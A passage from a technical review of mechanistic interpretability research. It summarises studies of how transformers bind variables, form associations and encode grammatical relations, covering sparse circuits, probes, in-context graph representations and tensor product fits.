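$$W\,\text{vec}\big((f_5-f_1)\,r_{2}^\top\big),$$

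with $r_2$ the role vector for second place. The result is the same for any other pair of sequences with that substitution, so a role code gives rise to fixed offsets. Unbinding is a linear operation, so linear probes will work. And a sparse autoencoder can assign one feature to each combination of filler and role. A researcher who finds an offset, a working probe or a tidy dictionary has found something that a tensor product predicts, but a plain list of role-tagged features, like the one Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, would produce all three as well.

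McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to use a plain list of unrelated features, because it would require a separate vector for every word in every position. The list and the tensor product also differ in what they predict for combinations held out of the data used to fit them. If "scientist" never appears as a subject in that data, a tensor product still predicts the vector for a sentence in which it does, whereas a list of unrelated features gives no prediction. Finding out which description is right requires testing real models, and both teams have since fitted tensor products to several.

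Some connectionists in the 1980s thought such theory was unnecessary because a network with the right learning rule would find its own representation. Smolensky replied that someone would still have to explain how the representation worked, and that observing networks had already proved inadequate for this on its own. Wattenberg and Viégas recommended, among other things, starting with models small enough to examine fully, trained on tasks that require composing items, to see which encoding they learn.

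## Evidence from small models trained on known relations

An experimenter can control both the task and the data of a small model by inventing a task, defining its relations, and training the model on nothing else. The model then cannot learn relations from other text, and the experimenter can change a single relation and observe the effect. The experimenter knows the right answers in advance, but not how the model will reach them. Because a model can get every answer right by a procedure that nobody anticipated, someone still has to examine its internal computations.

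### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to read short programs. Sixteen lines each assign a digit or an earlier variable to a letter, and a last line asks for the value of one letter. A shortened example is:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, three steps back from z. The lines for k and m are distractors. Each assignment is a relation stated in the text, like the one between Ann and pie, but here the model must combine up to four of them. In early versions of the task, models could succeed by using shortcuts, such as picking the value at the end of the longest chain, so Wu and colleagues changed the sampling to produce programs with several long chains.

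The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained from scratch on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 steps it stayed near 12%, about the rate for guessing among ten digits, because the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. At this stage the model mostly gave the digit on the first line, or the one on the second line if there was one. This is often correct because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. A second jump, starting around step 14,000, took accuracy to 99%, and the finished model answered over 99.9% of unseen programs correctly.

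Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. In another test, Wu and colleagues kept 10% of the letter-digit pairs out of the training data, and the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not relying only on memorised pairs.

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to see how the finished model follows a chain. They replaced single token vectors with those from a run on a copy of the program with a different starting digit, say 5 instead of 8. If the model then answered 5, the patched vector contained the number. In the example above, the number would appear first at the "8", then at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the query. Patching the outputs of single attention heads showed which heads moved the number between tokens. A head in layer 6 was responsible for most of the first hop, heads in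 layers 7 to 9 carried out the second and third, and three heads in layer 11 moved the result to the query. One head in layer 8 contributed to both the second and third hops, so the model doesn't have a separate part for each hop.

In the vectors on the right-hand side of the assignments, ten directions were enough to predict the digit and 26 were enough to predict the name of the variable on that line. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. So each vector stores a name and its value in separate directions, much like the slots of additive binding. A later head can use the name to find the right vector and copy the digit from it.

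Linear probes gave a different impression when Wu and colleagues trained them to read the current values of all the variables from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got 31% of the assigned values right and the complete table right only 9% of the time. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but it more likely keeps a table that is spread over the lines and never collected in one vector. Their explanation can't be quite right, because the query comes last and the causal mask keeps it from affecting any earlier vector. When the model processes "z = q", nothing in the text has indicated whether z will matter.

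The model kept the first-line shortcut throughout training. When the answer is on line 1, the trained model still copies that digit to the final position in the first layer or so. The systematic mechanism is added to the shortcut and overrides it where necessary. This explains why, on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, accuracy falls sharply if the answer is on line 1 but stays high if it is further down.

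The account still has gaps. In four-step programs, the signal that Wu and colleagues were tracing disappears after the second step, although the model answers correctly. The model also handles chains of up to 13 steps when the answer isn't near the top of the program. Twelve layers that each advanced the number by one hop could not do this, so the model must use some faster route or another shortcut. The head-by-head tracing also comes from only one of the six training runs. The other five had similar accuracy curves, but this is weaker evidence that they work the same way internally.

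### Transformers with most of their weights removed

Even a small network has millions of weights, and most of them affect its output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

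Gao and colleagues wrote twenty tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they ran a search for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons, or single channels of an attention head or the residual stream) that could do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

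One task requires the model to remember a variable's type. A program sets the variable "current" either to an empty set or to an empty string, and later the model must continue "current" with ".add" or "+=". Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with two steps:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the token that holds the value, either the set or the string.
2. A head in layer 6, at the later mention of "current", uses the name as its query, finds the token that now carries the same name, and copies its type to the final position.

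The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, with 100 connections to the rest of the network. The assignment model seems to follow the same plan, since the name also ends up beside the value there. The name resembles a binding ID, except that it has a meaning because it is the variable's own. This pair of heads is a form of induction head, in which one head tags a token with what came before it and a later head searches for the tag. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of small transformers that combine variable binding with arithmetic, notes that binding often relies on this circuit and that the circuit's basic operation, recall by association, also matters in large models.

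The model still reached the target accuracy when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit, and it did badly when they froze only the circuit. For the circuits they interpreted by hand, they also checked their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching. But they say only that they "believe" the model uses the algorithm they describe for the type-tracking circuit, whereas they are confident about a simpler circuit of 12 nodes that closes quotation marks. They traced the type-tracking circuit on a version of the task in which the variable is always called "current", so it is unclear whether the same channels handle other names.

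The effect of freezing a node can depend heavily on the value it is frozen at. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set twelve neurons in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capitals fell by 27%. Giving the neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same value for every question, so they could hardly have held the link between a country and its capital. Freezing nodes at their average avoids this mistake. It is still a weaker test than the one Gao and colleagues would like their circuits to pass, in which any two values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. Their circuits often fail that test. Patching between paired inputs alone would have missed the step that copies the variable name, because the two programs in each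 pair share that name.

Gao and colleagues' best test of prediction used a circuit for a structural relation, the nesting of brackets. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the model they studied and in dense models of similar ability.

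Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and making the weights sparser at a fixed size worsens the model's predictions. Larger sparse models were more capable and had smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps between the two. Changing the "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model changed the dense model's choice of closing quote. They didn't test the variable circuit this way.

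A small circuit also describes the model on only one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so understanding what it does in one task doesn't establish what it does in another.

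### How associations form during training

Language models also learn lasting associations, such as the one between fish and ponds. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the weights should encode these associations early in training. They used ordinary text, so they knew the text's statistics in advance but had not written the relations themselves.

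Their theory covers a transformer with attention but no MLPs, in which each vector has one coordinate per vocabulary word. Training starts with all weights close to zero. The exact effect of many training steps is intractable, but for small weights one term of the gradient is much larger than the rest. Keeping only this leading term gives a formula for each matrix. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix and the value matrices are approximately

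$$W_O\approx s\eta\,B,\qquad V\approx\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top .$$

The matrix $B$ records which word follows which:

$$B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|\mathcal V|},$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The matrix $\Phi$ records which words tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text before a given word. A third matrix, $B^\top B$, scores two words as similar if they follow the same words, which makes them roughly interchangeable. The query-key weights combine all three.

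The powers of $\eta$ show the order in which the parts develop. A value matrix grows more slowly than the output matrix because it can affect the prediction only through the output matrix, which starts near zero. The query-key weights have a factor of $\eta^4$, so they grow even more slowly. In this theory, a model first learns which word comes next on average, then what to copy from earlier words, and then which earlier words to attend to.

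Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 in the first 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 at the end. People can also recognize the word associations in the matrices: "red" with "truck" and "balloon" in $B$, "she" with "he" and "they" in $B^\top B$, and "fish" with "pond" and "lake" in $\Phi$.

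They then compared the theory with Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The theory matched the model closely in nearly every layer early in training, but the match weakened as training continued, starting with the earlier layers.

They also describe association, which is less specific than a relation. The words that $\Phi$ links to "fish" include "pond", "catch" and "big". Each gets a score, but the score doesn't show that a pond is where a fish lives or that catching is what people do to it.

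### Composing relations in an artificial world

If a model has learned two relations, can it combine them? Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied this with a network simple enough to solve mathematically. It is a deep linear network and not a transformer. It has no attention and reads no text. It gives each entity $a$ a position $x_a$ and each relation a displacement $r$, and training on the fact that $a$ stands in relation $r$ to $b$ reduces the size of

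$$x_a+r-x_b .$$

This is the fixed offset from the mathematical proposals, built into the network by design. Rydel's experiments therefore show when a network that uses offsets can draw a conclusion it wasn't trained on, but they can't show that a network would learn to use offsets on its own.

Think of places on a map, where $r_x$ is one step east, $r_y$ one step north and $r_z$ one step north-east. The law to discover is $r_z=r_x+r_y$. Suppose the network has seen that $b$ is east of $a$, that $c$ is north of $b$, and that $c$ is north-east of $a$. Adding the first two errors and subtracting the third gives

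$$(x_a+r_x-x_b)+(x_b+r_y-x_c)-(x_a+r_z-x_c)=r_x+r_y-r_z .$$

The positions cancel, so if the network fits all three facts, the law must hold, and it then applies to every other place on the map. But if all the north-east facts concern places that appear in none of the east or north facts, the network can fit every fact perfectly with a wrong $r_z$, and more training on the same facts won't fix it. Rydel proves that the facts determine a law exactly when some weighted sum of them cancels the positions and leaves the law.

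One extra fact can therefore greatly improve a network's accuracy. Rydel trained networks on facts that did not determine the law, then added a single fact that joined the two ends of a known path. After 2,000 more passes, networks of depth one, two and three answered 77%, 100% and 100% of the untrained compositions correctly. Copies trained for the same number of passes without the extra fact answered 11%, 3% and 3% correctly.

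A network takes time to learn even a law that the facts determine. In the shallow network, the error on a law is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates, and the network learns a law late if it depends on weakly supported terms. Typical learning times for sixteen laws in these networks ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes. The theory predicted most of these times to within one measurement interval.

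Language models also sometimes fail to combine facts they know. Yavuz tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The models answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions, though they answered nearly all the one-step questions. Rydel's theory offers one possible reason, but a transformer can also fail in other ways, such as by looking up the first fact too late to use it for the second.

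### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a working mechanism found in a network is the only one to find, as this section has assumed so far. They trained tiny multilayer perceptrons, not transformers, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These different algorithms give the same output, so the output alone doesn't reveal which one a network uses.

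One network trained to compute XOR had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possibility. It contained 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 different ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also searched in the other direction, first choosing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if exchanging the neurons' values between inputs always had the effect that the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. This is more troubling because researchers usually trust this kind of test most.

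Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

XOR is an extreme case because its two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few ways to tell rival explanations apart. The assignment programs are far more varied, and the tests on long chains and unusual program lengths rule out many alternatives. Still, Wu and colleagues tested one account of their model and did not search for others that might fit equally well.

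In several later studies, researchers examined whether the problem extends to real language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that it must, because a large model has so many subsets of connections that some with little overlap will add up to almost the same output by coincidence. Yavuz found something similar when a model answered two-step questions. Patching twelve chosen neurons usually made the model give the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar" for a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the effect. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower.

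Circuits with different components can still work the same way, however. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later, after A B C, must produce D. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two rules that rely on different components, and the tests did detect it. On this evidence, much of the variety comes from the search procedure, which returns one of many equivalent circuits.

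By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it found are not interchangeable. Both results may be right, because it varied the choices made in the analysis, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs. Neither result justifies assuming that two circuits for the same task are equivalent without testing them on each other's inputs.

To choose among explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, favour those that are simple and hard to vary, meaning that one can't change their details and still fit the data. Méloux and colleagues had found that simplicity alone did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more varied interventions when several mechanisms are each sufficient, and a comparison with randomly initialised networks, which have no learned mechanism to find.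 This comparison matters because, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a sufficiently flexible way of matching an algorithm to a network can pass more than 80% of exchange tests even when the network is untrained. Wu and colleagues' swaps used a few fixed linear directions, so they are much less prone to this problem.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more when the question is how a model encodes a relation, because two explanations that place the relation in different vectors can't both be right unless the model stores it twice.

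### From small models to large ones

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They alter the parts of one model that don't matter for a task, producing variants that use the same algorithm. If a second model's vectors resemble the variants' vectors about as closely as the first model's do, they treat the two models as equivalent. The method worked on networks whose algorithms Sun and Toneva had written by hand.

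They then applied it to a task in which John and Mary go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model must answer "Mary". On this task, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters were rated equivalent, so one could study the small model to understand the large one. But the average similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was only 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. A model's family mattered more than its size. Purpose-built networks belong to no family, so this result makes it harder to justify generalising from them.

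The general plan of placing a name beside its value and finding it later by matching seems to carry over to larger models. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) found attention heads that connect uses of a variable in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and similar heads recurred across programming languages. These models have about 200 times as many parameters as the small model that learned to follow assignments. But heads that do the same job don't necessarily use the same directions or marks. A model trained on all kinds of text may also have several methods where a small one has room for only one.

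The shortcuts are the findings least likely to apply to models trained on ordinary text. The small model learned to check the first line because of how Wu and colleagues generated their programs, and ordinary text would not teach that shortcut. Models trained on ordinary text will have learned other shortcuts from their own data, and studying small models cannot identify them.

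## Evidence from reading token vectors

Training a model on ordinary text doesn't produce a list of the relations it has learned, but researchers can easily record its token vectors. Without changing the model, they run it on a text, save the vectors from one layer and look for a simple formula that recovers a known relation from them. If the formula also works on new texts, the vectors contain the relation in a form that a person can write down, although the model may not use it.

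### Grammar as distance and direction

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree. In "The cat chases the mouse", the words "cat" and "mouse" both attach to "chases", so each is one step from the verb and they are two steps from each other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between vectors reproduce these step counts. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$, fitted on parsed sentences so that

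$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\approx d(w_i,w_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $w_i$ and $d$ is the number of steps between two words in the tree.

The square is important because ordinary distances cannot match the number of steps between words in every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each is one step from the verb and two steps from the others. With ordinary distances, the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, every link in the tree can be a step of length one in its own perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words $k$ links apart is then $k$.

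Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes turning the distances into a tree by connecting each word to the word closest to it. According to Oliver's Notes, this method recovered 79.8% of the links in parsed text from the Penn Treebank when applied to layer 7 of the smaller BERT, and 82.5% when applied to layer 15 of the larger one. These scores ignore the type and direction of each link.

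A distance is the same in both directions, so the probe can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". Hewitt and Manning found a second matrix that encodes each word's depth in the tree, but depth doesn't distinguish these sentences either, because the subject and the object are equally deep.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) added the missing information by using angles. Its polar probe is also a single matrix, but it is trained on two objectives. The squared lengths should still match the step counts, and the transformed differences $B(h_i-h_j)$ should point the same way for links of the same type and be perpendicular for links of different types. Averaging the transformed differences over all links of one type, such as subject links, gives a typical arrow for that type. A new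 link is assigned the type whose arrow it lines up with best, and whether it points along or against that arrow shows which word depends on the other.

They fitted the polar probe on 11,827 sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources. To test the angles, they compared pairs of links in new sentences and calculated how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, against 74% for the structural probe and 50% for chance. A stricter score counts a link only if the pair of words, the type and the direction are all correct. On this score, the polar probe reached 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7b and 60.6% on Mistral-7B, all at layer 16. The Llama-2-7b result was nearly double the structural probe's.

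The causal mask may explain part of BERT's lead. BERT has no such mask, so its vector for "cat" can contain information about the later word "chases". In Llama-2-7b, the mask prevents this, so any information linking the two words has to be in the vector for "chases".

This description is simple. Each grammatical relation is a fixed offset between two vectors after a linear map, and 128 dimensions were enough for the best results. The offsets also stayed stable as sentences grew longer. In "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", the words of the main clause had almost the same positions in a two-dimensional plot as in "The book fascinates my teacher".

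However, the description can't be exact. In "big red ball", both adjectives attach to "ball" by the same type of link, so the same arrow should lead from "ball" to both and put them at the same point. But the tree puts them two steps apart. A follow-up, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), extends the method from grammar to meaning.

### Words on an arbitrary graph

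Subjects and objects appear throughout a model's training data, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested relations that existed only in the prompt. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then listed the words visited on a random walk, in which each step went to a word directly beside, above or below the last. Llama-3.1-8B was given this list with no explanation and had to predict the next word.

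Park and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the two directions in which they varied most. After a long enough walk, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. Words arranged in a ring or a hexagonal lattice formed those shapes instead. To measure the effect, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

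$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is now the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is one for neighbours and zero otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours on the graph move closer together.

The effect needs a long prompt. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the grid experiment with walks of 1,400 tokens, and the model needed about 1,000 tokens before it gave the valid next words a combined probability of about 90%. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with a ring and found only part of the ring after 200 tokens and a clear ring after 1,400.

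The new arrangement doesn't always replace what the model learned in training. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. But with enough context, the model predicted well according to the scrambled order.

Park and colleagues noticed that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise. They concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict. To test this, they moved the last token's vector along the first two components to another word's average position. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. Using three components raised the figure to 68%. These directions therefore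 have some influence on the output, though Park and colleagues called the method rudimentary.

Arditi offers a simpler explanation, in which the model needs no map. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so an induction circuit can solve the task by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. Arditi switched off the 32 attention heads that most resembled induction heads, and accuracy dropped from about 0.90 to 0.40. Switching off 32 previous-token heads, which carry information from each token to the next, reduced it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

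The grid in the plot survived the loss of the induction heads but not of the previous-token heads, which suggests that these heads create it. Arditi tested the idea on random vectors by adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j .$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. One such step was enough to make a clear grid appear, because mixing makes the vectors of nearby words more similar. In a ring, for example, the original vectors are nearly perpendicular, but after mixing, neighbours contain parts of each other and have a cosine similarity of about 0.67. Words two places apart share one neighbour and have a similarity of about 0.17, while words further apart share nothing and remain nearly perpendicular.

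On this account, the grid is partly a product of the averaging, and no single position needs to contain it. A single vector contains the current word plus something from the previous one, much like additive binding with one slot for each. Arditi's plots of single vectors fit this account. Where "math" followed "plane", the vector tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

But previous-token heads work from the start of a text, while the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear. Arditi acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain this delay. The toy model also adds whole vectors, whereas a real head can pass on only a small part of a vector.

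Kowalyshyn and colleagues think that copying and knowledge of the graph work together. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend. This argument is not convincing, because principal components are perpendicular by construction, and mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs might also produce both shapes. Their version of the energy measure should also have fallen as the ring became clearer, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828.

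Their steering experiment is better evidence. They took the average difference between vectors from grid texts and vectors from ring texts, and added a multiple of it to the last vector of new ring texts. The model's predictions moved 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did a difference calculated with shuffled labels. The vectors therefore contain a usable signal of which graph the text came from. But steering was much less effective for links that the ring text had not contained, so copying probably still explains much of the model's predictions.

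### Fitting a tensor product to recorded vectors

The polar probe and the graph plots each describe one aspect of the vectors. A complete description would allow a researcher to calculate the whole vector without running the model. Zhang and McCoy attempted this with the tensor product code, in which each filler vector is multiplied by a role vector and a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ turn the sum of the products into an ordinary vector. They fit it in four steps:

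1. They write each input as pairs of fillers and roles. "The carpenter will see the magician" becomes carpenter as subject, see as verb and magician as object.
2. They run the network on the input and record the vector they want to explain.
3. They combine the current filler and role vectors according to the formula, which gives a constructed vector.
4. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between the constructed vector and the recorded one. The network itself doesn't change.

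After many inputs, researchers test the result on new ones. Their main measure is $R^2$, the share of variation among the recorded vectors that the constructed vectors account for.

Zhang and McCoy began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single state, updated at each step. They used six networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. The first half of each network has to pass the whole sequence to the second half at once, so it must encode the order of the symbols. The fits had an average $R^2$ of 0.94. When Zhang and McCoy gave the second half of each network the constructed vector instead of the real one, it produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The variation that the fits missed evidently had little to do with the task. In one network, $R^2$ was only 0.83, but every output was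 right.

For transformers, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Three embedding models, which are trained to represent a whole text as one vector, gave $R^2$ values between 0.90 and 0.94. For three language models, they used the last layer's vector at the full stop, where earlier work had found a summary of the sentence. $R^2$ was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. So a sum with one part for each word in its role explains most of the variation in the language models' vectors, but leaves 26% to 36% unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is looser because the language models were not trained to represent a sentence in that vector.

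These numbers are better evidence for a sum of parts than for a tensor product. The filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for only 82 words, and the role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. With that many dimensions, the formula can assign an unrelated vector to every combination of word and role, like the list of role-tagged features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. A good fit therefore can't show that the vectors for "carpenter" as subject and "carpenter" as object have anything in common.

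A better test is to leave some combinations out of the data used for fitting, since a plain list would have no entry for them. Zhang and McCoy did this with seven nouns that never appeared as subjects and seven others that never appeared as objects. On sentences with at least one missing combination, the average $R^2$ for the embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on other sentences. In the same test on the recurrent networks, the constructed vectors led to the right output 94% of the time on average, though only 82% in the worst case. This is good evidence that those networks reuse a word's vector in different roles. Zhang and McCoy did not report the test for language models.

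Zhang and McCoy also specified the roles by hand, so the fit shows how well a given set of roles works without showing which roles the model uses. Because every sentence followed one template, the subject was always the second word. The role labelled "subject" might therefore be "second word" or "first noun", and only sentences with varied grammar could tell these apart. The template also has a single clause, so the fit doesn't show how a model keeps Ann paired with pie and Pete with jam. They chose fixed structures deliberately, to be sure of what the vectors contained, and left more varied ones to future work.

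### Four tools from one fit

If tensor products explain what other methods have found, it should be possible to calculate those methods' tools from the fitted vectors. Zhang and McCoy did this for four methods.

The simplest case is the analogy, which uses the fixed offset derived earlier. Here, the offset replaces one subject, such as "doctor", with another, such as "lawyer". In one embedding model, ModernBERT, the calculated offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones. Adding the calculated offsets found the right sentence at least as often as the usual method, which takes the offset from two other sentences.

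A linear probe for the subject takes three steps. The first approximately reverses $W$ and $b$ to recover the tensor product, the second unbinds the subject role, and the third compares the result with each filler vector. All three are linear, so they combine into one matrix,

$$W_{\text{probe}}=F\,(u_{\text{subj}}^\top\otimes I)\,W^{+},$$

where $F$ contains the filler vectors, $u_{\text{subj}}$ is the unbinding vector, $I$ is an identity matrix and $W^{+}$ is the approximate inverse of $W$. For EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, about the same as a probe trained in the usual way. For ModernBERT it managed 90%, against 99% for the trained probe.

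Zhang and McCoy built a sparse autoencoder with one feature for each of the 159 combinations of word and role. These features reconstructed the vectors with an average $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for trained autoencoders. Both scores are higher than those of the original fits to language models because an autoencoder starts from the real vector, not from a list of words. The autoencoder has two features for "carpenter", one as subject and one as object, much like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. Here the fitted formula explains how the two features are related.

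The last tool is activation patching. The prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Standard patching would run the model again with "actor" in place of "linguist" and exchange vectors between the two runs. Zhang and McCoy ran the model once and calculated the other vector from the fitted difference between the two words. Across the layers and token positions of three language models, the effects of calculated and standard patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher. Patching probably has little effect at many positions under either method, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Even so, the result shows that the fitted difference includes what the model needs to name the right person, which good reconstruction alone would not show.

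All four tools come from the same fit, so their successes aren't independent confirmations of it. But they do show that a person who understands the one formula also understands why offsets, probes and dictionaries work on these sentences.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A successful probe may have learned the relation from its own training data, with little help from the vectors, or it may read information that the model never uses.

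Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the first possibility by fitting their polar probe to a network with random weights. The probe scored 50%, no better than chance, so it can't create the types of link on its own. They also measured the original vectors without a probe, and these scored 80%. This is probably because nouns cluster together and so do verbs, so the difference between any noun and any verb points in roughly the same direction. A good part of the 95% therefore comes from word classes rather than relations.

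*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree without training a probe, by connecting each token to the earlier token with the nearest vector. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, groups of consecutive tokens were most likely to form connected pieces of the tree in the middle layers. This was less common in shuffled text, where adjacent tokens also mix, so that mixing can't be the whole explanation. But the method detects only that nearby words have similar vectors, and it doesn't label the links with grammatical types.

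Shuffled labels are another useful control. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict properties of words from BERT's starting embeddings, using lists of properties compiled by people. On one list, the models scored 0.25 out of a possible 0.27, and 0.10 out of a possible 0.13 after the properties were shuffled. The researchers describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, which overstates the case, since 0.25 is two and a half times 0.10. Still, a score of 0.10 on meaningless labels shows that a probe's accuracy needs a baseline. When the researchers randomized only the words' categories, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.23, so a high score is poor evidence that the embeddings contain the relation between a word and its category.

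None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) examined this with the graph task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They reproduced the grid-like vectors in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2-13B. The models predicted valid next words when they could continue the walk directly. But when the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens came before the answer, they struggled, even though their vectors matched the graph equally well.

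In a harder test, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of a walk, some of the models scored over 75%, so the rule was not too hard for them. The vectors of the words in the rule examples also matched the grid less closely than those in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that researchers can decode them but the model doesn't use them for the task. Arditi's explanation predicts this result, because if the arrangement is only a by-product of copying, there is no reason to expect it to help with other tasks.

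Probes can also miss information that a vector contains. One of Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks reversed sequences perfectly, so its vector must have encoded the first symbol, but a trained linear probe identified that symbol only 59% of the time.

### Whether a deep vector still represents its token

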